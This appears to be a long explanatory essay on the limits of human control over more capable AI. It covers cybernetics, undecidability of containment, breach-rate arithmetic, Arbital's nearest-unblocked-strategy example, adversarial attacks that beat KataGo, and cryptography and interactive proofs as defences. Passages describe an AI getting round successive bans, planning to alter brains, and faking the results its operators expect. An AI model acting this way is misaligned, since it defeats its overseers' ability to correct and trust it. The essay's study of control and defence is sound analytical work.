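Some writers on AI go further and take the law to imply fundamental limits on human control over more capable systems. Sceptics ask how a bound on rows and columns could imply this. On the most natural reading, people are the defender, the AI is the opponent, and capability means the number of moves available. One defence of the claim is that advanced AIs fill the human environment and constantly disturb it, so people need a correction channel with enough capacity to cancel the effects. On this account, people set the machines' policies, while the machines gradually shape what people do. Other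 writers reverse the roles, treating the AI as the regulator, and conclude that it must be roughly as complex as humans to survive as an independent agent among them.

The argument about a correction channel applies the law soundly if each disturbance needs its own response. If a few general responses can deal with most disturbances, the channel can be much narrower. Yampolskiy's use of Ashby's cybernetics has the same gap, and closing it would require showing that a few general responses can't deal with most of what a superintelligence might do.

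A regulator can also use the capacity of others. Ashby noted that, by the law of requisite variety, Hitler's own power to regulate Germany amounted to one man-power, although people commonly described his control as total. A dictator exceeds that limit by getting millions of others to regulate on his behalf, and he then depends on them. People could likewise use trusted machines to watch other machines, but much of the difficulty would then lie in establishing which machines to trust.

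Ashby's game is too favourable to the defender in one respect, because the defender always sees the opponent's move and can answer it before the outcome occurs. A mouse can do this when it sees a cat approaching and bolts for its hole. A thermostat in a water bath, however, detects a cold flask only once the water has begun to cool. A regulator that relies on errors for its information can never be perfect, because perfect regulation would remove those errors.

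Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, illustrate the difference with a cow. If the cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. But when ice-cold air blows past the cow, the cow's temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in its skin have already sensed the cold. The reflex triggered by cooled blood serves only as a reserve. A defender who meets a new kind of attack has no such early warning and may have to learn from the damage, which is useless if the first attack is fatal.

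### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby's theorem is much narrower than their paper's title, which says that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Taken at face value, the title would mean that a weaker party who cannot model a smarter opponent cannot defend against it.

Conant and Ashby consider a system whose states occur with fixed probabilities, a regulator that chooses a response, and an outcome that depends on both. They define successful regulation as making the entropy of the outcome as small as possible. Suppose the system has three equally likely states. In two of them, the regulator always produces outcome A. In the third, it chooses with equal probability between a response that leads to A and one that leads to B. Outcome A then has probability 5/6 and B has probability 1/6, so the entropy is about 0.65 bits. If the regulator instead always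 chooses the response that leads to A, the entropy falls to zero.

The general proof works in the same way. If a regulator sometimes gets one outcome and sometimes another from the same state, it can lower the entropy of the outcomes by shifting probability towards whichever is more common overall. So a regulator that minimises the entropy gets a single outcome from each state. It might still choose at random between two responses that lead to the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby count this as needless complexity. The simplest optimal regulator therefore gives one response to each state, which makes its response a function of the state. This is all that "model" means in the theorem.

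A function can assign the same response to every state, so by this definition a wall, which responds identically to everything that hits it, could count as a model of a battering ram. The AI researcher John Wentworth, whose post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* goes through the same argument, objected that model-making usually means reconstructing a system's variables or structure from information about it. In that sense, he considered the paper's claim "simply false". In the same comment, quoted in the discussion of *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, he wrote that the paper had perhaps the "most misleading title and summary" he had ever seen in mathematics.

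Low entropy is also a poor measure of safety. By the theorem's standard, a thermostat that reliably heats a living room to 350°F would score very well. In the discussion under *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, one critic imagines streets that tend to fill with garbage. A regulator that fights the garbage succeeds only on some days, so its results vary. One that does nothing gets filthy streets every day, so it counts as the better regulator. Another participant defends Conant and Ashby by saying that "good" here means good at keeping things regular, and they did state their definition openly. Wentworth adds that one can choose a variable whose entropy falls as results improve, although he concedes that the original proof doesn't cover this.

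Commenters on *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* also disagree about the theorem's scope. As the post presents it, the theorem assumes that the regulator observes the state of the system. A room thermostat instead measures the outcome, which is the room's temperature, so one commenter argues that the theorem does not apply to it or to any other feedback controller. Others reply that one can divide the feedback loop into short time steps and apply the theorem to each.

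Wentworth's repaired version comes closer to the slogan. The regulator receives some data and has to choose what to store before it learns which task it faces. If the possible tasks are so varied that any difference in what the data reveal about the system could change the best response, the regulator has to store all of that information. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model inside, which suggests that the original theorem does not generalise easily. Their own version relies on how an observer can interpret the agent.

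For a weaker party, the original theorem adds little to the law of requisite variety. A defender must be able to tell the opponent's moves apart if they need different responses, but if one response works well against all of them, the defender needs no model of the opponent's mind. Wentworth's version is more worrying because an opponent with many kinds of attack can set the defender many different tasks, and the defender must have stored the relevant knowledge before finding out which task it faces.

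### The undecidability of containment

If a stronger agent is a computer program, the theory of computation limits how well a weaker defender can check that it is harmless before letting it act. The limit comes from the *halting problem*, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024), a work on law, logic and computation, gives the example of software that calculates tax returns, whose users would like to know that it will finish.

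Alan Turing showed that no program can solve this problem in every case. Suppose a program H could. A programmer could then write a second program, T, which takes the code of any program X and uses H to check whether X would stop if given its own code as input. If H outputs yes, T runs for ever, and if H outputs no, T stops. When T is given its own code, it therefore runs for ever if H's output is that T will stop, and stops if H's output is that T will run for ever. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

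Alfonseca and colleagues use this result to show that no program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether running the program on that input will harm people. Suppose a test called Harm could do this. For any program T and input I, we could write a new program that first runs T on I, sealed off from the world, and then does something harmful. The new program would do harm exactly when T stops on I, so applying Harm to it would tell us whether T stops. That would solve the halting problem, so Harm cannot exist.

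Alfonseca and colleagues apply the argument about arbitrary programs to a superintelligence by assuming that it could simulate any other program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world, and perform at least one harmful action. They conclude that containment is incomputable. They also cite Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. For example, no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program accepts exactly one password.

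But it is easy to write a password checker that plainly accepts only one password, by comparing whatever the user types with a single stored word. Even without a general test, people can prove things about particular programs, especially ones they have designed with a proof in mind. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) makes this point about AI and proposes building systems that are guaranteed to halt, so that questions about their alignment become decidable. It acknowledges that such a system could still be misaligned.

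Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply. They note that engineers already verify restricted kinds of software, such as train scheduling systems, but argue that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change could not work under such restrictions. This claim about usefulness goes beyond the theorem, and a defender who mainly wants to stay safe could accept a much less useful machine.

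Their definition of containment also requires a strategy that stops harmful actions and allows all the others. Containment is easier if the strategy may also stop harmless actions, since it can always block everything. A more practical inspector would approve a program only after finding a proof that it is safe. If the proofs are sound and cover the harms that matter, this inspector never approves a dangerous program, although it will reject some safe ones. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) shows that no finite set of rules can avoid these rejections. It also describes an imaginary machine that can answer every halting question about ordinary programs. Even that machine could not solve the halting problem for machines like itself, so a better inspector would still face a limit, though a higher one.

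An observer who watches a program for long enough will see any harm it does, but no finite period of good behaviour proves that it will never do harm. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) takes its title from logicians' labels: a finite search can confirm a true Σ₁ statement and refute a false Π₁ statement. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) describes a "slow copy" of a program, which wastes a fixed number of steps and then does exactly what the original does. A tester who stops watching before those steps run out learns nothing about what the program does next. The same paper identifies constraints under which the safety of an agent with tools is decidable, and shows that lifting any one of them makes it undecidable.

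Real computers have finite memories, which weakens the theorem in principle but helps very little in practice. A machine with n bits of memory and no outside input has at most 2ⁿ states, so within that many steps it must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat for ever. With only 300 bits, that limit exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Small programs can also behave in surprisingly complicated ways. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of busy beavers, simple machines that write as many symbols as possible on a blank tape before stopping. One with five working states runs for 47,176,870 steps, and one with six runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴. When they wrote, nobody knew whether another five-state machine could beat that one. Mathematicians settled the question in 2024 with a computer-checked proof, which shows that people can sometimes solve hard individual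 cases of an undecidable problem with enough work.

Limits on computation apply to the stronger agent too. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* emphasises that advanced AI will never solve the halting problem. A superintelligence therefore has no general method for deciding whether an arbitrary piece of defensive software contains a flaw. But an attacker needs only one flaw in one system, and can often find it without a general method.

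Haider adds an argument from Löb's theorem, a relative of Gödel's incompleteness theorems. It implies that a consistent formal system cannot in general prove that everything it proves is true. She imagines an AI called Deep Thought 1.0 that acts only when it can prove that the consequences will be good, and that must design a more powerful successor. It cannot predict everything the successor will do, so it wants a general proof that the successor's reasoning is sound. Löb's theorem rules out such a proof if the successor reasons in the same system or a stronger one. Haider concludes that no containment mechanism can be foolproof. But Deep Thought 1.0 could require a separate proof for each action and check it, because checking a proof is mechanical even when finding it takes a far more capable agent. This might be slow, and a correct proof would guarantee good consequences only if its assumptions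 about the world were true.

Haider also discusses paradoxical orders such as "Disobey this order", which no agent can carry out. No AI can therefore obey every possible command, but a defender can be safe without that kind of obedience. She recommends accepting a small error rate and spending resources on detecting and limiting dangerous behaviour.

Yampolskiy begins his wider case by arguing that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it, yet he has found no proof or rigorous argument that people can control advanced AI even in principle. This is a reasonable complaint, but the lack of a proof that control is possible does not prove that it is impossible. He defines the problem as how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence", which includes benefits that a cautious defender might give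 up. He studies only the worst case because, he argues, anyone who could control a self-improving superintelligence could also control simpler systems. But failure in the worst case would not show that simpler systems are uncontrollable, as he recognises by leaving the easier cases for future work.

### How far the second premise holds

The second premise is false as a universal claim. A table with a million rows and a single column can have "safe" in every cell, in which case the opponent's variety makes no difference. The theorems on computation do not establish the premise either, because they rule out a general test for dangerous programs but leave open whether a particular defence has a gap.

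The premise is more plausible as a claim about probability. Suppose each effect an opponent can produce has one chance in 1,000 of getting past the defence, independently of the others. An opponent with 10 effects then has about a 1 per cent chance of having at least one that works. With 1,000 effects the chance is 63 per cent, and with 10,000 it is over 99.99 per cent. This is a good reason to expect trouble from a far more capable agent in a rich domain, where its methods have so little in common that the failure of one is little evidence that the next will fail.

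The calculation fails if the effects all depend on the same thing, as when every way of cutting a fence wire sets off the same alarm. So anyone who relies on the premise has to show that the opponent can do at least one thing that the defender has no safe answer to or will not answer in time.

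## Why a defence that holds today may fail in the long run

A gap in a defence does no harm until somebody finds and uses it. The argument's third premise is that a far more capable agent will find one, given time. Whether that is true depends on the *breach rate*, the chance that a defence fails in a given period if it has held until then.

### The arithmetic of repeated exposure

If the orchard fence has a breach rate of 1 per cent a year, its chance of lasting a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Its chance of lasting a thousand years is about 1 in 23,000. If the rate stays constant, better steel only delays the breach. Lowering the rate to 0.1 per cent a year gives the fence about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years.

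But a breach rate can fall. If hₜ is the rate in year t, the chance that the defence is still intact after n years is

S(n) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

Each year's failure rate is the chance that the defence fails that year, given that it has held so far, so the years need not be independent. Whether the defence lasts depends on how fast these rates fall.

| Breach rate in year t | Intact after 100 years | After 1,000 years | For ever |
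|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 37% | 0.004% | 0 |
| 1% at first, shrinking by a tenth each year | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1/(t + 10) | 9% | 1% | 0 |
| 1/(t + 10)² | 92% | 91% | 91% |

If the chance of failure in year t is 1/(t + 10), it falls from 9 per cent in the first year to 1 per cent in the 90th and 0.1 per cent in the 990th, but the chance of surviving indefinitely is still zero. The chance of surviving year t is (t + 9)/(t + 10), so the chance of surviving n years is 10/11 × 11/12 × 12/13 and so on, which cancels to 10/(n + 10) and tends to zero as n grows. The same happens with a lower starting rate. A rate of 1/(t + 99) starts at 1 per cent and leaves about an even chance of surviving a century, but the chance of survival still tends to zero.

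A defence has some chance of lasting for ever only if its breach rates, added up over all future years, have a finite total and no single rate is 100 per cent. If the rate starts at 1 per cent and shrinks by a tenth each year, the total is 0.1. If the rate in year t is 1/(t + 10), the total grows without limit, though very slowly. The chance of ever being breached can't exceed the total, so a defender who will tolerate a 5 per cent risk for all time can succeed by keeping the total below 0.05. Probability alone therefore doesn't mean that every defence must eventually fail, and anyone who claims that a defence will fail in the long run has to explain why its breach rates would not drop quickly enough.

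One neglected weakness is enough to keep the yearly risk of failure from falling towards zero. An owner might improve the fence around an orchard so quickly that it would probably stand for ever, but still employ a caretaker who has a constant 0.1 per cent chance each year of taking a bribe to let thieves in. Over a long enough period, the caretaker will almost certainly take one, and the apples will be stolen even if the fence holds.

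Owners also have to infer the breach rate from experience. A fence with a breach rate of 3 per cent a year has nearly a 5 per cent chance of getting through a century untouched, so a quiet century is only moderate evidence against a rate that high. The owner's estimate can also fall as quiet years accumulate, even though the fence is no stronger. Suppose the true rate is constant and the owner begins by treating every value from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. After n quiet years, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/(n + 2) chance of a breach in the next year, which is about 1 per cent after a century. The estimates for successive quiet years add up to infinity, so the owner should still expect a breach eventually.

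The risk so far has been per year. If each attempt carries a risk instead, the attacker's speed also matters. A fast program might need only a few seconds to make a hundred attempts, which might take a burglar a lifetime.

### Why blocking one route may not help much

An intelligent opponent can study a defence for weaknesses, which a storm cannot do. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* uses this difference to explain why computer security is harder than building bridges. A bridge engineer has to find one design that stands up, whereas a security engineer needs a design that defeats every attack the opponent can think of. If every attack so far has failed, that is evidence that the next one will fail too, but not proof.

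An opponent's learning can cancel out the defender's. An owner who closes a tenth of the remaining gaps each year, without opening new ones, might expect the breach rate to fall by a tenth each year. But if thieves get better at finding gaps by a ninth each year, the rate stays the same, since 0.9 × 10/9 = 1. Repairs can also open gaps. Arbital's example is the reflector in the German Enigma cipher machine, which sent each letter back through the wheels. This made the cipher more complicated, but it also meant that no letter could stand for itself, which greatly helped the codebreakers. A repair can also fail without being badly made. In a computer-security experiment described in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), the attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code, although these rounds were part of continuing contests, not independent trials.

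An opponent blocked from one route will often take a similar one. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes how this could happen with an AI whose programmers try to rule out bad behaviour case by case. The AI's goal is human happiness, and at first it tells jokes and helps people take out their rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it thinks of giving people heroin. The programmers notice in time and penalise that, so it plans to use cocaine. They ban every drug on the official list, and it starts work on a new one. After further bans it considers building a separate machine to give the drugs, then paying people to do it, then running an advertising campaign. When the programmers ban that too, it goes back to taking out the rubbish. The bans seem to have worked until the AI becomes too capable for anyone to edit and thinks of altering people's brains directly.

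The AI chooses the option X that scores highest on its current goal. The programmers add a penalty that covers X, and the AI switches to something they find acceptable. When its range of options grows, it finds a new best option X′, which resembles X as closely as the penalty allows. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains why this resemblance is likely. The AI's goal probably ranked the banned behaviour highly, and it will tend to rank very similar behaviour highly for the same reasons.

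These programmers are changing the AI's goals, while a fence doesn't change the thief's, but the thief searches for another route in the same way. Suppose the apples are worth £1,000 to a thief, who could get them by cutting the wire for £50, buying a ladder for £60 or bribing the caretaker for £500. If the owner makes the wire impossible to cut, the thief can buy the ladder and be only £10 worse off. To prevent the theft, the owner has to close off whole kinds of route, or make every remaining one cost more than the apples are worth.

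The problem doesn't arise everywhere. Arbital gives three conditions for it:

- The agent looks for whatever achieves its goal, so that something similar to a blocked option can take its place.
- The domain is rich, with too many similar options for the defender to be sure of having described them all.
- The defender cannot state exactly which outcomes are acceptable.

Someone who bans the centre square in noughts and crosses can check that no other square is strategically equivalent. Chess is far more complicated, but its rules define checkmate exactly, so a programmer never needs to patch a chess program's definition of winning. Human law often meets all three conditions. When a legislature bans a profitable practice, businesses frequently adopt another that barely complies.

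A commenter on the Arbital article objected that a machine which maximises a score minus a list of penalties looks "totally doomed" from the start, so sensible engineers would build something else, and the problem tells us little about AI in general. The reply was that other designs may turn out to involve the same kind of maximising once someone works out the details. This dispute matters to people building an AI, but a defender cannot choose the design of an opponent that somebody else built, or that nobody built. Arbital also suggests letting the AI use only strategies that people have approved, instead of any they have not banned. A defender can do something similar by admitting only people with a key, but this protects only the entrances the defender knows about.

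### An opponent that can predict the defender

If a defender's repairs follow a pattern, the opponent can plan around them. In the extreme case, habryka's model, the stronger agent can predict the weaker one completely. He calls exploiting this ability "diagonalizing", after Georg Cantor's proof that no list can contain all the real numbers. Cantor took a list of decimals and changed the first digit of the first number, the second digit of the second, and so on down the diagonal. The changed digits formed a new number that differed from every number on the list. Similarly, the stronger agent can simulate the weaker one, see which scenarios it has prepared for and choose an action outside them.

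If there are few such actions, the stronger agent can find the best one by trying them all in its simulation. If there are many, it can start with one and keep improving it in small steps. Habryka adds that an adversary may count as "more competent" merely because it has more time to spend on the conflict. A patient opponent of ordinary ability could therefore have some of the same advantage over a defender with other things to do.

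If the stronger agent can predict everything the weaker one will do, the weaker one can only play minimax, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose an orchard has two gates and its guard can watch only one each night. A thief who predicts the guard perfectly will always use the other gate, so the guard should watch the one next to the more valuable trees and accept losses at the other. If the thief can predict everything except the toss of a coin, the guard can do better by tossing one every evening to choose a gate. The thief then gets past only half the time. Unpredictability works much better when failed attempts harm the attacker. If thieves come every night regardless of who is caught, the chance of ten nights without a theft is only 1 in 1,024. If there is just one thief, and the guard puts him out of action for good on catching him, the orchard has an even chance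 of never losing an apple.

Habryka's three counter-strategies (shutting off channels, removing hostile agents and acting erratically) each obstruct one step of such prediction. *Paranoia*, which he posted a few days earlier, gives historical examples of all three, and most of them show how serious the drawbacks of these strategies can be.

A general who suspects that the enemy has turned his spies can ignore their reports, and American courts keep much relevant evidence from juries for fear that lawyers will mislead them. Governments similarly guard against manipulation by recognising only official figures. During the Vietnam War, the CIA analyst Samuel Adams found what he considered strong evidence that the United States faced about 600,000 opponents, not the 250,000 of earlier estimates. The rules that kept out manipulated numbers also excluded his estimate, and a conference in Saigon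 settled on 299,000 Vietcong.

Removing hostile agents requires knowing who they are. After President Truman ordered loyalty checks on federal employees in 1947, the search for communists harmed many innocent people, but there were also real spies. Many people thought Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, whom the government executed for espionage in 1953, were innocent, but decoded Soviet messages that the government released in 1995 showed that Julius had belonged to a productive spy ring. Unpredictability can also stop working as a defence. Habryka gives the example of President Nixon, who wanted the North Vietnamese to believe that he might do anything to end the war, even use nuclear weapons. Habryka thinks randomness often forces an opponent to be more cautious, but he notes that the opponent may respond by manipulating so much information that randomness no longer helps.

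He acknowledges that actions in the model use no resources, so it cannot show when a counter-strategy is worth using. It also treats the conflict as zero-sum, so it cannot represent what a defender might achieve after getting free of the adversary. He considers learning to think from first principles just about the best strategy in such situations, but it isn't one of his three. He also concedes that the three strategies are based on another list of three things that merely seem to be the only options.

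An opponent that can model the defender can also corrupt the defender's evidence. Arbital notes that an AI with a realistic understanding of human psychology could guess what results its operators expect and arrange for them to see those results. A century without an observed breach would then be even weaker evidence about the breach rate.

### The angel problem

The mathematician John Conway devised a game in which blocking routes one at a time works in one version and fails in another that is almost the same. An angel stands on an endless chessboard. An angel of power 1 moves like a chess king, to any of the eight neighbouring squares, and an angel of power k can fly to any square a king could reach in k moves. After each of the angel's moves, a devil removes one square anywhere on the board. The angel can fly over removed squares but can never land on them. The devil wins if the angel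 has nowhere to go, and the angel wins if it can keep moving for ever.

When Conway, Elwyn Berlekamp and Richard Guy published the problem in 1982, they knew that the devil can trap an angel of power 1, but not whether it can trap every stronger one. Conway offered $100 for a proof that some angel could escape and $1,000 for a proof that none could. In 2006 four mathematicians, working separately, proved that a strong enough angel escapes. Two of them, András Máthé and Oddvar Kloster, showed that a power of 2 is enough.

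On an empty board, an angel of power 1 has 8 destinations and an angel of power 2 has 24. That difference of about 1.6 bits is enough for an angel that would certainly be caught to escape forever. The devil has an unlimited choice of squares on every turn and still loses to an angel of power 2, so simply counting each side's options would give the wrong winner.

Máthé's proof begins with a restricted devil that never removes a square the angel could have moved to on an earlier turn. He showed that if the angel can escape this devil, it can also escape the ordinary one. The angel then imagines that the left half of the board is missing and treats all the missing squares as the walls of a maze. It runs along the wall with its left hand touching it, and the devil cannot remove squares fast enough to close it in.

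An angel with fixed habits does much worse. Conway proved that the devil can catch any angel that moves north on every turn, however great its power. Suppose such an angel has a power of 10, and the devil wants to build a wall h rows to the north. The wall must be 10 rows thick, or the angel could fly over it. The angel can shift at most 10 columns sideways for each row it gains, so the wall must be 20h columns wide and contain 200h squares. The angel needs at least h/20 moves to cover half the distance. In that time the devil can remove h/20 squares, or 1/4,000 of the wall, spaced evenly along it.

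The angel can now reach only half the wall's width, and it needs at least h/40 moves to halve the remaining distance. That gives the devil time to remove another 1/4,000 of the part the angel can still reach. After 4,000 halvings the wall is complete, and because the board is endless, the devil can always start building far enough away to finish in time. An angel of power 10 that keeps going north therefore loses, while an angel of power 2 that can move in any direction can escape. A defender with far fewer resources might also contain a powerful opponent whose movements are predictable for long enough, but an opponent that understood this would have a good reason to change direction.

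### Experiments with the game of Go

In the angel game, both players can see the whole board and plan perfectly. In experiments with the board game Go, researchers repeatedly patched a very strong player that had weaknesses nobody had noticed. Go players take turns placing stones, and capture their opponent's stones by surrounding them. In the first study, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned by playing against itself. It can search ahead before each move, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches.

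Wang and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, to beat one fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could not read KataGo's internal settings, but it could submit any position to the copy's network and see the output. It used those outputs to predict KataGo's replies when planning its own moves, a practical version of the prediction habryka describes. The adversary trained against weak versions of KataGo first, then against stronger ones as it improved.

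The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing in such positions, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games. They trained another adversary against the repaired program, and it learned a different attack, now known as the cyclic attack. In this attack, KataGo builds a large ring of stones, wrongly evaluates the ring as safe and loses the whole group. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

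This adversary won 97 per cent of games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits a move, a level well beyond the best human players. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits. Yet it plays Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the attack from its game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server.

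In December 2022, KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions typical of the cyclic attack. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but a retrained version won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was KataGo's own continued training on attack positions. The second was nine rounds of training in which a defender and an attacker took turns to learn. The third was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the kind of neural network KataGo uses.

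| Defence | New attack | Attacker's win rate | Defender's visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, to December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 91% | 512 |
| Training on attack positions, to December 2023 | Cyclic | 65% | 4,096 |
| Training on attack positions, to May 2024 | Cyclic | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, by the final attacker | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, by a newly trained attacker | 81% | 512 |
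| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 78% | 65,536 |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then prevents it from recapturing. The other attacks were all variants of one idea. People find these variants so similar that they can defend against one about as easily as another, but a program that had learned to stop one often failed against the next. This resembles the nearest unblocked strategy problem, with a training process searching for an attack that still works.

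The defences did make attacks harder. The new attacker that beat the arms-race program 81 per cent of the time at 512 visits won only 4 per cent at 4,096. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, the cyclic attack's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65 to 27 per cent when KataGo increased its search to 65,536 visits. During the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might yet produce a fully robust program. But they chose how much computing to spend on each attack, so their results are not the breach rates in the survival formula and cannot show whether those rates would have fallen fast enough.

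Training against varied opponents seems to help. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022), an earlier study of two much simpler games, found that attackers needed longer to beat players trained against whole populations of opponents. In one of the games, attackers found no winning trick until the researchers let the players send each other messages, leaving the rest of the game unchanged. This supports habryka's advice about closing channels.

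*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) later reported a similar outcome in a different two-player game. AI players trained against varied opponents were harder to exploit than one trained alone, but a dedicated attacker eventually won more than half its games against each of them. Human players could also beat them fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as a defensive posture and well-timed low kicks.

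In the Go experiments, the adversary beat KataGo even though amateurs can beat the adversary and KataGo beats amateurs. Being far better at the game did not make KataGo safe, so a defender may not become secure by becoming more capable. A stronger agent may also have weaknesses that a weaker party could exploit. But the adversary had practised against a copy of KataGo that never changed. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update themselves while an attacker is still learning, and a far more capable agent might well do the same. It might also never let anyone have a copy to practise on.

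## Defences that do not require matching the opponent

Patching a fence or a Go program is a race with the attacker, because each repair stops only attacks like those the defender already knows about. Some defences avoid this race by relying on a fact that limits every attacker, however capable. The fact may be about arithmetic or physics, or it may be that the defender has far more soldiers. Such a defence can stop attacks that nobody foresaw, but it does nothing against an attack that the fact doesn't cover.

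### Secrecy

Suppose an orchard's owner wants to tell a buyer the harvest date without thieves finding out. If they already share a list of random digits, they can use it as a *one-time pad*. The owner writes 14 September as 1409 and adds the next four digits of the pad, say 7362, one digit at a time, keeping only the last digit of each sum. The result is 8761, and the buyer subtracts the same pad digits in the same way to get back to 1409.

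A thief who intercepts 8761 learns nothing about the date. If the pad had read 6462, the same digits would have meant 23 September, and that pad was as likely as the real one. Every possible message has exactly one pad that would have turned it into 8761. The thief may still guess September because apples ripen then, but could have guessed that without the intercepted message. A machine that tried every pad would produce every date, with nothing to show which was right.

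Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that this *perfect secrecy* requires a key with at least as much entropy as the message. If M is the message, K the key and C the encrypted text, then

H(M) = H(M | C) ≤ H(M, K | C) = H(K | C) + H(M | K, C) = H(K | C) ≤ H(K)

The first equality defines perfect secrecy, which means that seeing the encrypted text leaves the thief exactly as uncertain about the message as before. The term H(M | K, C) is zero because anyone with the key can read the message. The result resembles the law of requisite variety, except that the key has to match the message rather than the thief's abilities, which don't appear in the formula. The drawback is that hiding a million random digits takes a million digits of key, which someone must deliver safely beforehand.

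The proof assumes that the digits are random, that nobody else has them and that nobody uses them twice. If the owner encrypts two messages with the same digits, a thief can subtract one encrypted text from the other. The digits cancel out, leaving the difference between the two messages, which is often enough to work out both. Soviet manufacturers duplicated thousands of pages of one-time pads during the Second World War. American codebreakers used the duplicates to read part of the traffic, including messages about Julius Rosenberg.

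A pad also does nothing to stop people altering messages. A thief who guesses that 8761 stands for 1409 can replace it with 9761, and the buyer's lorry will come on 24 September. To prevent this, the owner and buyer can agree on a prime number p, larger than any message, and on two secret random numbers a and b below p. With each message m the owner sends a tag

t = am + b (mod p)

which is the remainder when am + b is divided by p. Even a thief who knows m and t can only guess the tag for a different message, because all p possibilities remain equally likely. If p is about a trillion, a forgery has one chance in a trillion of passing. Each message needs a fresh a and b. If the owner makes p ten times larger every year while the number of attempted forgeries stays the same, the yearly risk falls tenfold each time. Those risks have a finite total, so the tag is a durable defence in the strict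 sense.

Most everyday encryption gives up perfect secrecy in return for short keys. With a 128-bit key, a machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all, and each extra bit doubles the time with almost no extra work for the defender. But nobody has proved that there is no quicker method than trying every key. The widely used RSA system relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a large number, and in 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a big enough quantum computer could find them quickly. An opponent can also record messages today and decrypt them once it has a method, so the encryption may have to withstand abilities that nobody has yet.

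Attackers usually bypass the mathematics of a cipher. They can photograph the pad, bribe the buyer, or plant a program that reads the message before the owner encrypts it. Researchers have recovered RSA keys by recording the faint sounds a laptop makes while decrypting. Shannon's theorem limits what a thief can learn from the encrypted text, but not what he can learn in other ways, such as looking at the trees to see when the apples will be ripe.

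### Checking a stronger party's answers

A weaker party may want a stronger one's answers without having to trust it. In an *interactive proof*, a *verifier* with little computing power questions a *prover* with unlimited computing power about some claim. An honest prover can almost always convince the verifier of a true claim, but no prover has more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

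The standard example concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A ring of six points and a pair of separate triangles both have six lines, with two meeting at each point, yet no relabelling turns one into the other. That is easy to see with six points, but for large graphs nobody knows a method that is always quick. A prover who claims that two graphs are isomorphic can simply show the relabelling. For the opposite claim there is no known certificate that a verifier could always check efficiently, as Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework*, point out. A conversation works instead:

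1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. The verifier relabels its points at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover has to name the graph that the verifier chose.

If the graphs differ, an all-powerful prover can always tell which one was shuffled. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled graph could equally well have come from either, so the prover can only guess. *MIP*=RE* (2020) stresses that unlimited computing power makes no difference, because the graph the prover receives does not contain the information. A false claim has a one in two chance of surviving one round, about one in a million (1/2²⁰) of surviving 20, and about one in a trillion of surviving 40.

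The verifier has to keep the coin tosses secret, an assumption that *The Connes Embedding Problem* (2021) states explicitly. A prover who could see them would pass every round. Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser showed that anything provable with private coins is also provable by some other protocol in which the prover sees the tosses, as *Some Facets of Complexity Theory and Cryptography* explains. Even in that protocol, the prover must not be able to predict the tosses.

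The method also works for problems far beyond graphs. *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?* (2007) discusses the same protocol and asks how people could recognise a machine that solves problems no ordinary computer can. Adi Shamir proved that a weak verifier can check the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took. Such problems include whether a player can force a win in many board games. A verifier can even confirm that a given program will halt, which no program can decide in every case, by questioning two all-powerful provers who share quantum entanglement but cannot communicate. Police rely on a similar assumption when they question suspects in separate rooms, and both methods fail if the people or provers being questioned can secretly communicate.

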